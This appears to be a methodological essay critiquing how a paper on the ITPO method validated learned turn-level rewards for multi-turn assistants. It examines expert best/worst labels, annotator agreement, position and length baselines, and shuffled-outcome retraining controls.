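The four printed conversations, all document-writing tasks, come with notes that explain the labels. The user first asks for a piece about a Multichain partnership with Singular and how it fits into an incubation program. The hidden target text is about cryptocurrency projects. In it, an organisation called DeFi Launch runs the incubator, Singular is a "yield farming" protocol (a service that pays people for depositing tokens), and there are new investment pools involving Bikini Finance and several named tokens.

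In three of the conversations, the experts marked the first draft as the worst. According to the notes, these drafts named the wrong incubator, misdescribed Singular, or left out Bikini Finance and the tokens. But the user had not yet mentioned any of these details, so the assistant could have got them right only by luck. It could have asked before writing, and it had been instructed to ask when a request was unclear.

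The experts apparently judged each draft against the target, which is stricter than asking whether it was a good reply to the previous message. The outcome reward also compares a draft with the target, so the experts' agreement with the reward model is less surprising than it would be if they had used a standard of their own. The agreement also suggests that the reward model may have learned to apply the outcome reward's standard for the whole conversation to individual drafts. That is part of what a developer wants from turn rewards, though it is narrower than a general sense of what makes a reply good.

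The comparison also doesn't show how much each turn contributed. In one high-performing conversation, the user replied to the worst-rated first draft by saying there had been a mix-up and naming Bikini Finance and the DeFi Launch community, the names the next draft needed. Since the outcome score depends on the final version of the document, an early draft can matter mostly through the reply it draws from the user. The labels can't show whether a plain question would have drawn out more or less.

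The notes can also be wrong. In the same conversation, the note on the best turn praises the fourth draft for naming three tokens, including one called fDLAUNCH, but the draft names only the other two. The label may well be right, since no earlier draft in that conversation covers the tokens. Still, the procedure that Wang and colleagues adopted to ensure high-quality labels did not catch the error.

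Other worst labels look hard to dispute. In one low-performing conversation, the experts labeled the third draft worst. It recommends "Muskingum Staking", but Muskingum is a river and a university in Ohio and has no meaning in cryptocurrency. They preferred the second draft, which had also invented a token but was otherwise usable. The reason for their choice is visible in the text, so a reward model that agreed with them could in principle have done so for the same reason.

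The experts were told to judge by response quality, which could mean accuracy, completeness, or how well a reply moves the conversation along. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work in which the phrasing of a question changed how well human ratings could separate two systems. The researchers in that work tried several phrasings and kept the one on which raters agreed most. Wang and colleagues do not describe testing their wording in this way.

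They also do not report how often the three experts agreed before adjudication, or whether the experts had seen the outcome scores, the reward model's picks or another model's suggestions. Seeing another model's suggestions can greatly affect how people label. For TRAJERRBENCH, a benchmark of AI agent failures that accompanies *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators worked from labels that language models had drafted. *TRAJDEBUG* therefore measures how often the final human label matched each model's draft, to check whether the drafts had swayed the annotators. Without similar information about the ITPO labels, it is hard to know how independent the experts, Gemini and the notes were of one another.

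More data would help answer these questions. Wang and colleagues place the other 28 labelled conversations in supplementary materials. The README of their code repository covers installation, data preparation, training and evaluation, but does not mention the human labels.

### How consistently people rate single turns

There is no figure for agreement among the three experts, so the best guide is how well people agree on similar judgments in other studies. Most studies report kappa or alpha, two families of statistics that equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They resemble the chance-corrected scores in the first table, except that they estimate the chance level from how often raters use each answer.

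The correction can make a large difference. For *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators rated how natural 421 user messages sounded. By majority vote, 82% of the messages were natural, but the alpha was only 0.07. One annotator called 12% of the messages natural and another called all of them natural. A majority label can therefore look settled even when the annotators hardly agree. Naturalness is unusually vague, so this is close to a worst case.

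Choosing the decisive step in a failed run by AI agents is more like the ITPO task, because annotators must pick one step from a sequence. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced with such systems did this independently, reaching an alpha of 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on which agent was to blame. After discussion, all the final labels were unanimous. If the ITPO experts started from a similar level of agreement, adjudication would also have left no trace of their disagreement in the final labels.

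An earlier study of the same problem, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), found that its three annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, even though each spent 23 to 31 hours on the work. Shen and colleagues had one human and one language model label the same 30 failed runs under the same instructions, and they gave the same answer on 15. Those runs averaged about 61 steps, much longer than ITPO's conversations, which made exact agreement harder to reach. Shen and colleagues also tested 10 of the human-marked steps and found that the agent's chance of success did not drop at 5 of them, which is more worrying for anyone who wants labels to measure contribution.

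Higher agreement figures often come from data that has already been cleaned. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a kappa of 0.91 for the decisive step on one subset of TRAJERRBENCH, but only on runs that were kept because at least two of three annotators had agreed. In *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), raters who scored individual chatbot replies reached a kappa of 0.70, but they had to re-rate any day's batch that fell below 0.6. Both procedures are reasonable ways to make a data set, but they remove the evidence of how difficult the judgment was.

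Conversations seem to be harder to judge than single replies. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of harmful teaching behaviour by AI tutors, reviewers agreed less on multi-turn conversations than on single exchanges in every subject and at every stage of review, with an average difference in kappa of 0.05. *SafeTutors* suggests two reasons: it can be unclear when in a conversation the problem appears, and an early turn that looks unhelpful may be a deliberate step toward helping the student. Reviewers with more training in the subject also agreed more with each other, with an average kappa of 0.81 in the most expert group and 0.68 among crowdworkers.

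That is a point in favour of Wang and colleagues, who used experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also supports using experts, because it found that they agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did. But the experts' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 depending on which quality they were judging, with a median of 0.55.

Annotator agreement also depends on the kind of turn. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, annotators agreed well on rule-like matters such as whether the assistant used the correct honorifics. They agreed less on how well it asked for clarification or steered the conversation, where several responses could be partly acceptable. *SocialPersona* (2026) found smaller differences in the same direction for 30 dialogue replies, with an alpha of 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for concreteness, and 0.65 for how fully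 a reply covered what it should. ITPO is largely meant to reward assistants for asking good questions early, so the turns of most interest may be the ones that experts find hardest to rate consistently.

In the best/worst task, an expert who thinks that three of the four turns are equally good must still name one of them as the best, and that label counts as much as one for an obvious blunder. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen tested a similar kind of comparison in a pilot study for their benchmark of human-written conversations (*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, 2026). People could say whether a reply was reasonable, but they struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and making them do so lowered agreement. Subasic and colleagues switched to a yes-or-no question, which the best/worst task does not offer.

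Detailed instructions can improve agreement. *InterMT* (2025), a data set of preferences about conversations with text and images, reports that a structured feedback form raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points. Its annotators also rated individual turns separately from the whole conversation, so researchers can distinguish a turn's own quality from its place in the conversation.

Even one person may not label consistently over time. In the study of game conversations, a single coder labelled the same 65 turns twice. The two passes agreed very well for most kinds of behaviour, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.96, but the kappa for "thinking aloud" was 0.40 because the coder's threshold had shifted after a pause.

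People who take part in a conversation may rate it differently from outside annotators. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) had outside annotators mark each turn of recorded conversations between people and a voice assistant. The average of the turn marks tracked the overall scores from outside annotators, but not those from participants. Ghazarian and colleagues note that outsiders could reread the conversation, while participants might forget what had been said. ITPO's experts were also outsiders, and because a language model played the user, no human participant could rate the conversations.

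How would unreliable labels affect the 75%? Suppose that a label names the truly best or worst turn with probability q, that the reward model finds that turn with probability a, and that both make their errors independently and at random among the other three turns. The expected share of matches is then

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)/3

Under these assumptions, Gemini's result limits how bad the labels can be. No model could match random errors more often than chance, so q would have to be at least about 0.91 for Gemini to reach 91%, ignoring sampling error. With q at 0.91, Norm-ITPO's 75% corresponds to an a of about 82%. Random mistakes by the experts would therefore have made the reward model look slightly worse than it is.

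Shared mistakes, by contrast, raise agreement. If the experts, Gemini and the reward model all favor the longer or more finished-looking draft, they will agree more often than their understanding of the content justifies. Neither adjudication nor a larger sample can correct a bias that all three experts share.

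## How well rules that ignore content can do

A content-blind rule picks the best and worst turns without reading them. For example, it might always pick the first turn as worst and the last as best, or the longest turn as best. If such a rule matched 75% of the experts' labels, the reward model's 75% would not be evidence that it had learned meaning. The reward model should therefore be compared with the best content-blind rule rather than with random picks, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

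### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Researchers in natural language inference encountered this problem in 2018. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A system that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always gives the most common label.

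In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypothesis alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two large data sets. MultiNLI has one test set with the same genres as its training data (matched) and one with other genres (mismatched).

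| Data set | Most common label | Hypothesis only (Gururangan) | Hypothesis only (Poliak) | Best model tested by Gururangan, with premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 86.5 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 77.0 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 |

On SNLI, an accuracy of 86.5% is 52 points above always guessing the most common label, but less than 20 points above a classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise.

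The cues came from shortcuts people took when writing the sentences. For SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Many contradictions contained words such as "nobody" or "no", many neutral sentences added a purpose, and many entailed sentences replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". Length was also a cue, because half of the written sentences with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

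Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. On SNLI, the best full model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition, so the full model had learned more than that classifier's cues. But it had learned less than its overall score suggested, and the same could be true of a model that assigns turn rewards.

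The size of the problem varies a lot between data sets. Poliak and colleagues tested ten, and on four of them the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. On another, which covers properties such as whether a person in a sentence was aware of an event, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. They recommend reporting this baseline for every new data set, since nobody can tell in advance which ones have the problem.

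*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences transferred better to other models' sentences than to SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns. Language models write both sides of ITPO's conversations, so those conversations may contain similar patterns.

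### Position

Wang and colleagues print four labelled conversations, which allow a small check. The text version of the paper includes seven of the eight labels, and the eighth is in an image.

| Conversation | Worst turn | Best turn | Matches for "first is worst, last is best" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-performing, no. 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Low-performing, no. 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| High-performing, no. 1 | 1 | (in image) | 1 of 1 |
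| High-performing, no. 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 2 |

The rule matches 4 of the 7 labels, and would match 4 or 5 of 8 with the last one included. In at least two of the three conversations where the experts labelled the first turn worst, both ITPO and Norm-ITPO gave that turn the lowest reward.

We can't generalize from four conversations that start from the same prompt to the other 28, because the opening request leaves out the same facts every time and the first drafts are likely to fail in the same way. It's also easy to find a rule that fits the labels after seeing them. "First is worst, second is best" matches 5 of the 7 labels, but a four-turn conversation allows 12 rules of this kind, and with so few labels, at least one will usually fit well.

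The design of the tasks gives better reasons to expect position to matter. Because the simulated user reveals details gradually, a later draft can include facts that the first could not. In the medical task, the assistant's instructions reserve turns 1 to 4 for questions and require a diagnosis by turn 5, or sooner if the assistant has enough information. A consultation without a diagnosis scores 0. A rule that always picks the last turn of a consultation as the best would probably be right quite often.

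Revision doesn't always help. In both low-performing conversations, the experts preferred the second draft to the later ones. The user kept asking for details they hadn't supplied, and the assistant made some up, including a blockchain called "Miles Chain" and a token called "Andersen SING".

Ghazarian and colleagues found that position also matters when people score whole conversations. In their data, later turns had more effect on the overall score, although they give no figure for the difference. It would make sense for a reward model trained on such scores to treat late turns differently. But the extra weight wouldn't always raise a late turn's reward, because a bad late turn would also count for more. It would tend to put both the highest and the lowest reward near the end, which doesn't fit "first is worst".

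There is also some evidence against a single rule for all tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tutoring example, the first reply had the highest turn reward, so ITPO doesn't always penalise first turns. Position could still be a cue, because the team trains a separate reward model for each task, and each could learn its own pattern.

### Length and formatting

ITPO's turn reward is a sum over tokens, so it can be written as

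S_k = (number of tokens in turn k) × (average token reward in turn k)

If every turn had the same average token reward, length alone would determine the ranking. With β = 0.005, the value that Wang and colleagues used for document writing, each token earns about 0.001 if the trained model gives it about 22% more probability than the reference model does. A 300-token reply then earns 0.3 and a 600-token reply earns 0.6. With Norm-ITPO's temperature of 0.4, the longer reply gets about 2.1 times as much credit.

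Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed a length effect of this kind in *LaSeR*, a paper on training models to check their own answers. They sampled 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. For each solution, they summed the per-token log-ratio between that model and its base model. The running total rose with length in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones in such tasks, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the total is an unreliable way to rank answers.

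In their set-up, unlike ITPO's, the log-ratio compares the probabilities of the model that wrote the text with another model's. The average of this log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It can't be negative, so some rise with length was to be expected. In ITPO, the policy writes the text, but the ratio compares the reward model with the reference model, so the average token reward can be positive or negative.

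The sign of a conversation's total reward determines whether a length rule would favour longer or shorter replies. For a conversation with outcome R, the total that minimises the training loss is log[R/(1 − R)], which is negative whenever R is below 0.5. Average document scores in Wang and colleagues' main evaluation rose from about 0.25 before training to 0.45 after it, which correspond to totals of −1.10 and −0.20. If the reward model reached such totals by lowering every token's reward a little, the longest draft would get the lowest reward. In tutoring, where the outcome is 1 or 0, the longest reply would get the highest reward in successful conversations and the lowest in failed ones. Wang and colleagues report correlations and slopes for the totals but not whether the totals are positive or negative, so the direction of any length effect in ITPO is unknown.

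Formatting is another possible cue, since the printed drafts are full of headings, bold labels and bullet points. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) describes how reward models can learn to favour lists and unnecessarily long answers because these features often accompany preferred answers in the training data. In its example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a shallow outline in bullet points. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. The paper's remedy is to have a language model write criteria for each request before it scores the answer.

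Wang and colleagues calculate their penalty for long replies separately from the turn rewards, so it doesn't remove a length effect from those rewards. The penalty is also small. They report it as 0.000005 per token, although the scores in their results imply 0.00005. Even at the higher rate, a 600-token reply loses only 0.03.

### Why 64 labels are too few

If the first turn were the worst in 75% of the 32 conversations and the last turn were the best in 50%, the rule "first is worst, last is best" would match 24 + 16 = 40 of the 64 labels (62.5%), compared with 48 for Norm-ITPO. The 75% and 50% are invented, but the printed examples make them conceivable.

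The rule and the reward model are scored on the same labels, so the right test is a paired one. Labels that both match or both miss don't show which is better. Let b be the number of labels that only the reward model matches and c the number that only the rule matches. The totals give b − c = 8, but not b or c individually. If the two were equally good, each label on which they differ would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

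| Only the reward model matches (b) | Only the rule matches (c) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.27 |

We would expect the row with 18 and 10 if the rule and the reward model miss independently of each other. In that case, a sample of 64 labels would detect a true gap of this size only about one time in three. The difference reaches the usual 5% threshold only if c is 2 or less. The reward model would then have picked the same turn as the rule in at least 38 of the rule's 40 matches, so it would behave much like the rule.

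A standard formula gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level:

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

Here g is the gap between the two match rates, 0.125, and d is the share of labels that only one of the two matches. If their misses are unrelated, d is about 0.44 and n is about 218 labels, or 109 conversations. If d is 0.25, as in the row with 12 and 4, n is about 124 labels. If d is 0.625, the largest possible value, n is about 312.

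Clustering would raise these numbers. With eight labels per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between paired differences from the same prompt, 218 would become about 680.

Researchers could still learn from the existing labels by looking at them one by one. If the reward model's misses were unrelated to the rule's, the model would match 18 of the 24 labels that the rule misses. A model that followed the rule would match none of them, and random picks would match about 6. A score of 18 would be strong evidence that the model used something other than this rule, even though the difference in totals was not significant. That could be another cue, such as length, so the check would have to use the best available combination of cues.

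The printed conversations show whether each reward model matched each label, so the other 28 may contain enough information for this count.

### A control that combines the cues

A better control would estimate how well all the obvious cues predict the experts' choices together, and then measure what the turn reward adds. For each turn k, record a list of cues x_k:

- its position, counted from both the start and the end
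- its length in tokens
- its formatting, such as the number of headings and bullet points
- its average log-probability per token under the reference model

The reference model's log-probability depends on the text, so it is not strictly content-blind. It belongs in the control because it measures how predictable the reply was before any training on outcomes, and because it limits the reward. No probability can exceed 1, so a turn's reward can be at most −β times the reference model's log-probability for the whole turn. This limit is higher for long or surprising replies than for short, predictable ones.

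A suitable model for the "best" labels is

P(turn k is labelled best) = exp(a·x_k + b·S_k) / sum over all turns j of exp(a·x_j + b·S_j)

where a is a set of weights for the cues and b is now the weight of the turn reward. The researcher first fits the weights with b fixed at zero, which gives a strong content-blind rule. Then they fit the model again with b free and compare the predictions of the two versions on new conversations. A second model of the same form can cover the "worst" labels. If the turn reward doesn't improve the predictions, the best/worst test provides no evidence that it contains more than the cues.

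The new conversations should come from prompts that weren't used in the fitting. Otherwise, the cue model could learn facts about one prompt, such as that the first draft about Multichain always goes wrong, and the baseline would look stronger than it is. This control also needs more than 32 conversations, because labels used to choose a rule can't also be used to test it fairly.

Wang and colleagues could do part of the work without human labels, because they already have turn rewards for all 400 conversations from which they drew their sample. They could count how often the lowest reward goes to the first turn or the highest to the longest, and measure how much of the variation in turn rewards the cues explain. If the cues explained very little, it would become hard to argue that rules that ignore content explain the 75%. If the cues explained most of the variation, finding out whether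 the rest tracked quality would require the human labels.

### When a cue is a sign of quality

One objection to such controls is that a cue can be a legitimate sign of quality. Later drafts may get higher rewards because they are better, as they contain facts the user had not mentioned before. A complete solution usually takes more words than an incomplete one. A control that attributes as much of the reward as possible to position and length therefore also removes some of the quality the reward model was supposed to detect, and even a model that judged every draft perfectly could seem to add little.

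Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about their easy examples. The word "animal" is a cue for entailment, but a dog really is an animal, and a model that never sees such examples may fail to learn the relation. The problem is that the cue and the label go together in too many examples, not that the cue makes any single example wrong.

Whether a cue is legitimate can also depend on the task. Gupta and colleagues give the example of bullet points, which might accompany correct answers in one field but be irrelevant in abstract mathematical proofs. A reward model that relied on them would do well in the first setting and fail in the second, and high agreement with experts in the first would not reveal the problem.

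Comparing turns that are alike on the cue meets the objection. If two replies have the same position and similar length and formatting, none of these features can explain why the experts prefer one. A reward model that still gives the preferred reply the higher reward must be using something else. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether length is a fair sign of quality.

The 400 conversations are well suited to a test that uses matched replies. For example, pairing conversations that share a prompt gives up to 1,400 pairs of third turns. Researchers could keep the pairs with similar length and formatting and ask experts which reply in each pair is better. Any rule that used only the matched features would be right half the time, the same as random picks. The existing labels can't be used here because they compare turns within one conversation, and those turns always differ in position.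 The two replies in a pair follow different user messages, so they should also be matched on how much the user had revealed by then.

Researchers could also keep the best/worst task but balance the sample, choosing four-turn conversations so that each position holds the best turn a quarter of the time and the worst turn a quarter of the time. Every rule based on position alone would then score 25%, the same as random picks. Gururangan and colleagues favour balance over deletion because deleting examples can create a new cue. If someone removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, and a classifier could learn that pattern instead.

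Matching and balancing control only for the cues that someone has thought to measure. Two replies of equal length may still differ in tone, confidence or the use of a stock closing phrase, and the reward model could be responding to any of these. Rewriting a single turn gives much tighter control, because the rest of the conversation stays the same.

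## Retraining the reward model with the signal removed or planted

A researcher can find out what turn rewards depend on by retraining the reward model with one thing changed. Changing only the random seed shows how much the rewards vary by chance. Shuffling the outcomes among conversations tests whether the rewards depend on the outcomes at all. The researcher can also plant a turn that decides the outcome and check whether the method finds it.

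### How steady ITPO's turn rewards are

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about noise. During training, they repeatedly scored the fixed set of 400 conversations and compared the results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. They compared:

- the turn rewards at each step with their average over the last 70 steps
- the turn rewards at adjacent steps
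- the turn rewards of ITPO with those of Norm-ITPO

They plot the correlations without giving the values in the text, and describe all three as high. The first levelled off early in training. In math tutoring, it levelled off sooner for turn rewards than for token rewards.

The correlation between adjacent steps is the weakest evidence, because one update changes the reward model only slightly. If each turn's reward drifts randomly with a correlation of 0.99 between adjacent steps, rewards 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

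The same drift also inflates the correlation with the final average, because that average includes the late steps being compared with it.

| When the drifting rewards are scored | Correlation with the average of the last 70 steps |
|---|---|
| 200 steps before the last 70 begin | 0.11 |
| 100 steps before | 0.30 |
| At the first of the last 70 | 0.81 |
| In the middle of the last 70 | 0.94 |

ITPO's rewards probably settled, because their curve levels off early and aimless drift would not cause that. The curve's climb towards 1 is not enough to show settling, since rewards that drift aimlessly and never settle produce the same climb. Comparing only the earlier steps with the final average would remove the overlap.

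The correlation between ITPO and Norm-ITPO is the best evidence of the three, because the two reward models learned from different sampled conversations. They also had different values of β in two of the three tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the learned preferences survive "differences in random initialization", but each reward model starts with the same parameters as the policy, so neither was randomly initialised. The two versions also share the same tasks, prompts and simulated user. A tendency of the starting model, or a cue built into the tasks, would appear in both.

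Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements, and validity is whether they measure the intended thing. A program that counted the words in each turn would be perfectly reliable, because it would rank the turns identically in every run. All three correlations measure reliability, so they are evidence against noise but not against reliance on a stable cue such as turn length.

A stronger test of reliability would start from a different language model and train on different prompts. It should also compare how the reward models rank turns within each conversation. If researchers pool the turns of all 400 conversations, two reward models can correlate well just because both give lower rewards throughout failed conversations, even if they disagree about which turn was best.

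### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps that look right depend on what an image classifier has learned. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered for the classifier's decision. The researchers reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting from the output layer, and redrew the maps. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, though they could still only guess on new images.

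Maps based on simple gradients changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed in the first test, no matter how many layers were random, and some resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers reset several blocks of layers, although the rank correlation between the old and new maps had dropped to about zero. People judging by eye would have missed the change. The best/worst test also relies on human judgment of the output, so a reward model might pass it without having learned much from the outcomes.

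The results of such tests depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed this for the test with random weights. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network may produce nearly the right map. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks with a less obvious answer. In one, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation gave different maps for the trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

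For turn rewards, a control could match the experts just because the best turn is obvious, for example if only the last draft is complete. Conversations are most informative when position, length and content point to different turns.

### Why an untrained reward model is an empty control

The random-weights test does not work for an implicit process reward model. If the reward model and the reference model start with identical parameters, both assign the same probability to any given token, so every turn has a reward of zero. The tie-breaking rule then determines which turns rank best and worst.

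Truly random weights would not help either. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tests whether Claude, a language model, still names a task when asked what a random network does. In ITPO, a random network would spread its probability roughly evenly over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so nearly every token would get a large negative reward and the longest turn would almost always rank worst.

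The log-probability of the text under the untrained model, without a ratio, is a more useful baseline. Yuan and colleagues used it to choose among sampled answers to math problems. The table shows averages over three models that wrote answers, and the last three rows are also averaged over sample sizes of 4, 16 and 64 answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer, no selection | 39.1% |
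| Untrained model, plain log-probability | 45.8% |
| Implicit process reward model, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit process reward model, DPO loss | 50.4% |

Selecting answers with a model trained on the cross-entropy loss, which ITPO also uses, gained 9.3 points over no selection, but selecting with the untrained model already gained 6.7. Both results come from choosing between whole answers. To test individual turns, Wang and colleagues could rank each conversation's replies by log-probability under the reference model and count how many of the 64 labels the ranking matches.

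### Four ways to remove the signal

The informative controls retrain the reward model in the same way but with changed outcomes. To keep the text identical, researchers should store the conversations from the original run and retrain only the reward model on them, in the same order. Retraining the policy too would complicate the comparison, since policies can improve even under random rewards, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) discusses. The retrained models would then score the 400 fixed conversations.

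One test retrains the reward model after randomly shuffling the outcomes across all conversations. The average outcome stays the same, but the text no longer predicts a conversation's outcome. If the turn rewards still match the experts about 75% of the time, the agreement came from the starting model, the text or the loss, not from the outcomes.

**This test shuffles the eight outcomes for each prompt among that prompt's conversations.** The reward model can still learn which prompts are easy, but not which of the eight conversations went well. If agreement survives this shuffle but not the wider one, the reward model was using features that distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how AI agents use past outcomes, similarly shuffles labels within each of 192 training blocks. The true labels gave a small benefit of 0.025, which turned negative in all five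 shuffled versions.

This test retrains the model on the same text without outcomes. The model learns to predict the next token in the assistant's replies, whether or not the conversation succeeded, so its log-ratio to the reference model measures how typical a reply is of the training conversations. High agreement between this log-ratio and the experts' choices would mean that familiarity alone can predict those choices. Other settings should stay the same as in the original run. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) compares DPO with ordinary training on the preferred answers, but it used a learning rate ten times higher for the ordinary training and acknowledges that the objective was not the only difference.

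This test retrains the reward model with each conversation's outcome replaced by its length in tokens, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A second version reverses the scale, so that short conversations score high. If either model matches the experts about as well as ITPO does, the best/worst test cannot distinguish a model that learned about success from one that learned about length.

If the original rewards had been noise, neither they nor the controls would match the experts more often than chance, except where a control introduced its own cue. The 75% agreement already rules out noise. The table gives the agreement to expect from each control under the remaining explanations.

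| Control | The original used a cue that needs no outcomes | The original learned a cue from outcomes | The original learned a semantic preference from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all conversations | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
| Shuffled within each prompt | Stays high | Falls, unless the cue marks easy prompts | Falls, unless the content marks easy prompts |
| Same text, no outcomes | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
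| Length as the outcome | High if the cue is length | High if the cue is length | Falls, unless better turns also tend to be longer or shorter |

The last two columns are almost the same in the first three rows. If successful tutoring conversations have longer replies, shuffling the outcomes removes the length cue along with everything else, so a fall in agreement would not be evidence that the original model had learned meaning. Only the length control helps to distinguish meaning from an artifact, and the only artifact it tests is length.

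*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same limit for models that analyse brain recordings. One classifier separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with a score of 0.836, where guessing would score 0.5. When the diagnoses were shuffled, the average score was 0.503. The paper concludes that the result depends on the diagnoses, but does not rule out other confounding. With its 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and 19 shuffled reward models would be enough to reach 0.05.

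No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained a turn reward model on shuffled outcomes. The closest is *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which divides the credit for an agent's action among its tokens using a teacher model that is given feedback on what the action led to. In a control, the teacher was given feedback from an unrelated run instead. On average, the token with the most credit received 0.38 of the action's total with the true feedback, 0.21 with the unrelated feedback and 0.17 with none. The division of credit therefore depends on whether the feedback fits the action. But the control used only one seed, and it measured how concentrated the credit was, not whether it reached the right tokens.

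*Reward Auditor* (2025) also uses a permutation test, but applies it to the scores of a finished reward model to check whether small changes to the text make the model less accurate. Because it does not retrain the model, it cannot show where the preferences came from.

### Why a model trained on shuffled outcomes may beat chance

The loss gives a reason to expect that a reward model trained on shuffled outcomes will have an agreement rate different from the 25% or so that one would naturally assume. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction that follows.

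The cross-entropy loss is linear in the outcome R, so its average over all possible shuffles equals the loss with every outcome replaced by the overall average, m. The total that minimizes this average loss is log[m/(1 − m)] for every conversation, the same formula as for a single outcome.

Setting m = 0.35 for document writing, midway between the average scores before and after training, gives a total of −0.62. The reward model has no information about which conversations deserve a higher reward, so it can fit this total simply by giving every token a slightly negative reward. In a conversation with 1,000 assistant tokens, each would get about −0.0006. At β = 0.005, the trained model would need to give each token about 12% less probability than the reference model does.

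The turn reward would then depend only on length. A turn of 150 tokens would get −0.09 and one of 350 tokens −0.22, so the longest turn would rank worst and the shortest best. If the experts had marked the longest turn worst in half of the 32 conversations and the shortest best in a quarter, this model would match 24 of the 64 labels, or 37.5%. If the experts preferred long drafts, it would do worse than random picks. These fractions are invented, but the example shows why researchers should measure the score of a model with no information instead of assuming 25%.

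Negative rewards are also easier to produce than positive ones. Take any group of replies to which the reference model gives a combined probability p. Because probabilities add up to 1, the average reward of that group, over fresh replies from the reference model, is at most

β log(1/p)

For the group of all possible replies, p is 1 and the limit is zero, so the average reward on fresh text from the reference model cannot be positive. It can easily be negative, since a model only has to become less certain about the next token. This would lower the rewards of predictable passages most, so the length rule is an approximation.

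The prediction also varies by task. In Wang and colleagues' main evaluation, math accuracy stayed below one half for every method, but the medical score rose from about 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Once the average passes one half, the length effect could reverse.

A small change to the loss would remove the cause of this length effect, which could also be present in ITPO itself. The loss would compare the outcome with σ(S + c) instead of σ(S), where c is the log-odds of the average outcome for that prompt. Since c accounts for the average, S only has to account for differences between conversations from the same prompt. With outcomes shuffled within each prompt, the best total S would be zero. Prompts whose eight outcomes are all 0 or all 1 would have to be left out, since their log-odds are infinite.

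### Planting a decisive turn

If agreement falls when the outcomes are shuffled, ITPO's rewards depend on the outcomes, but may still go to the wrong turns. To check this, a researcher needs conversations in which they planted the decisive turn.

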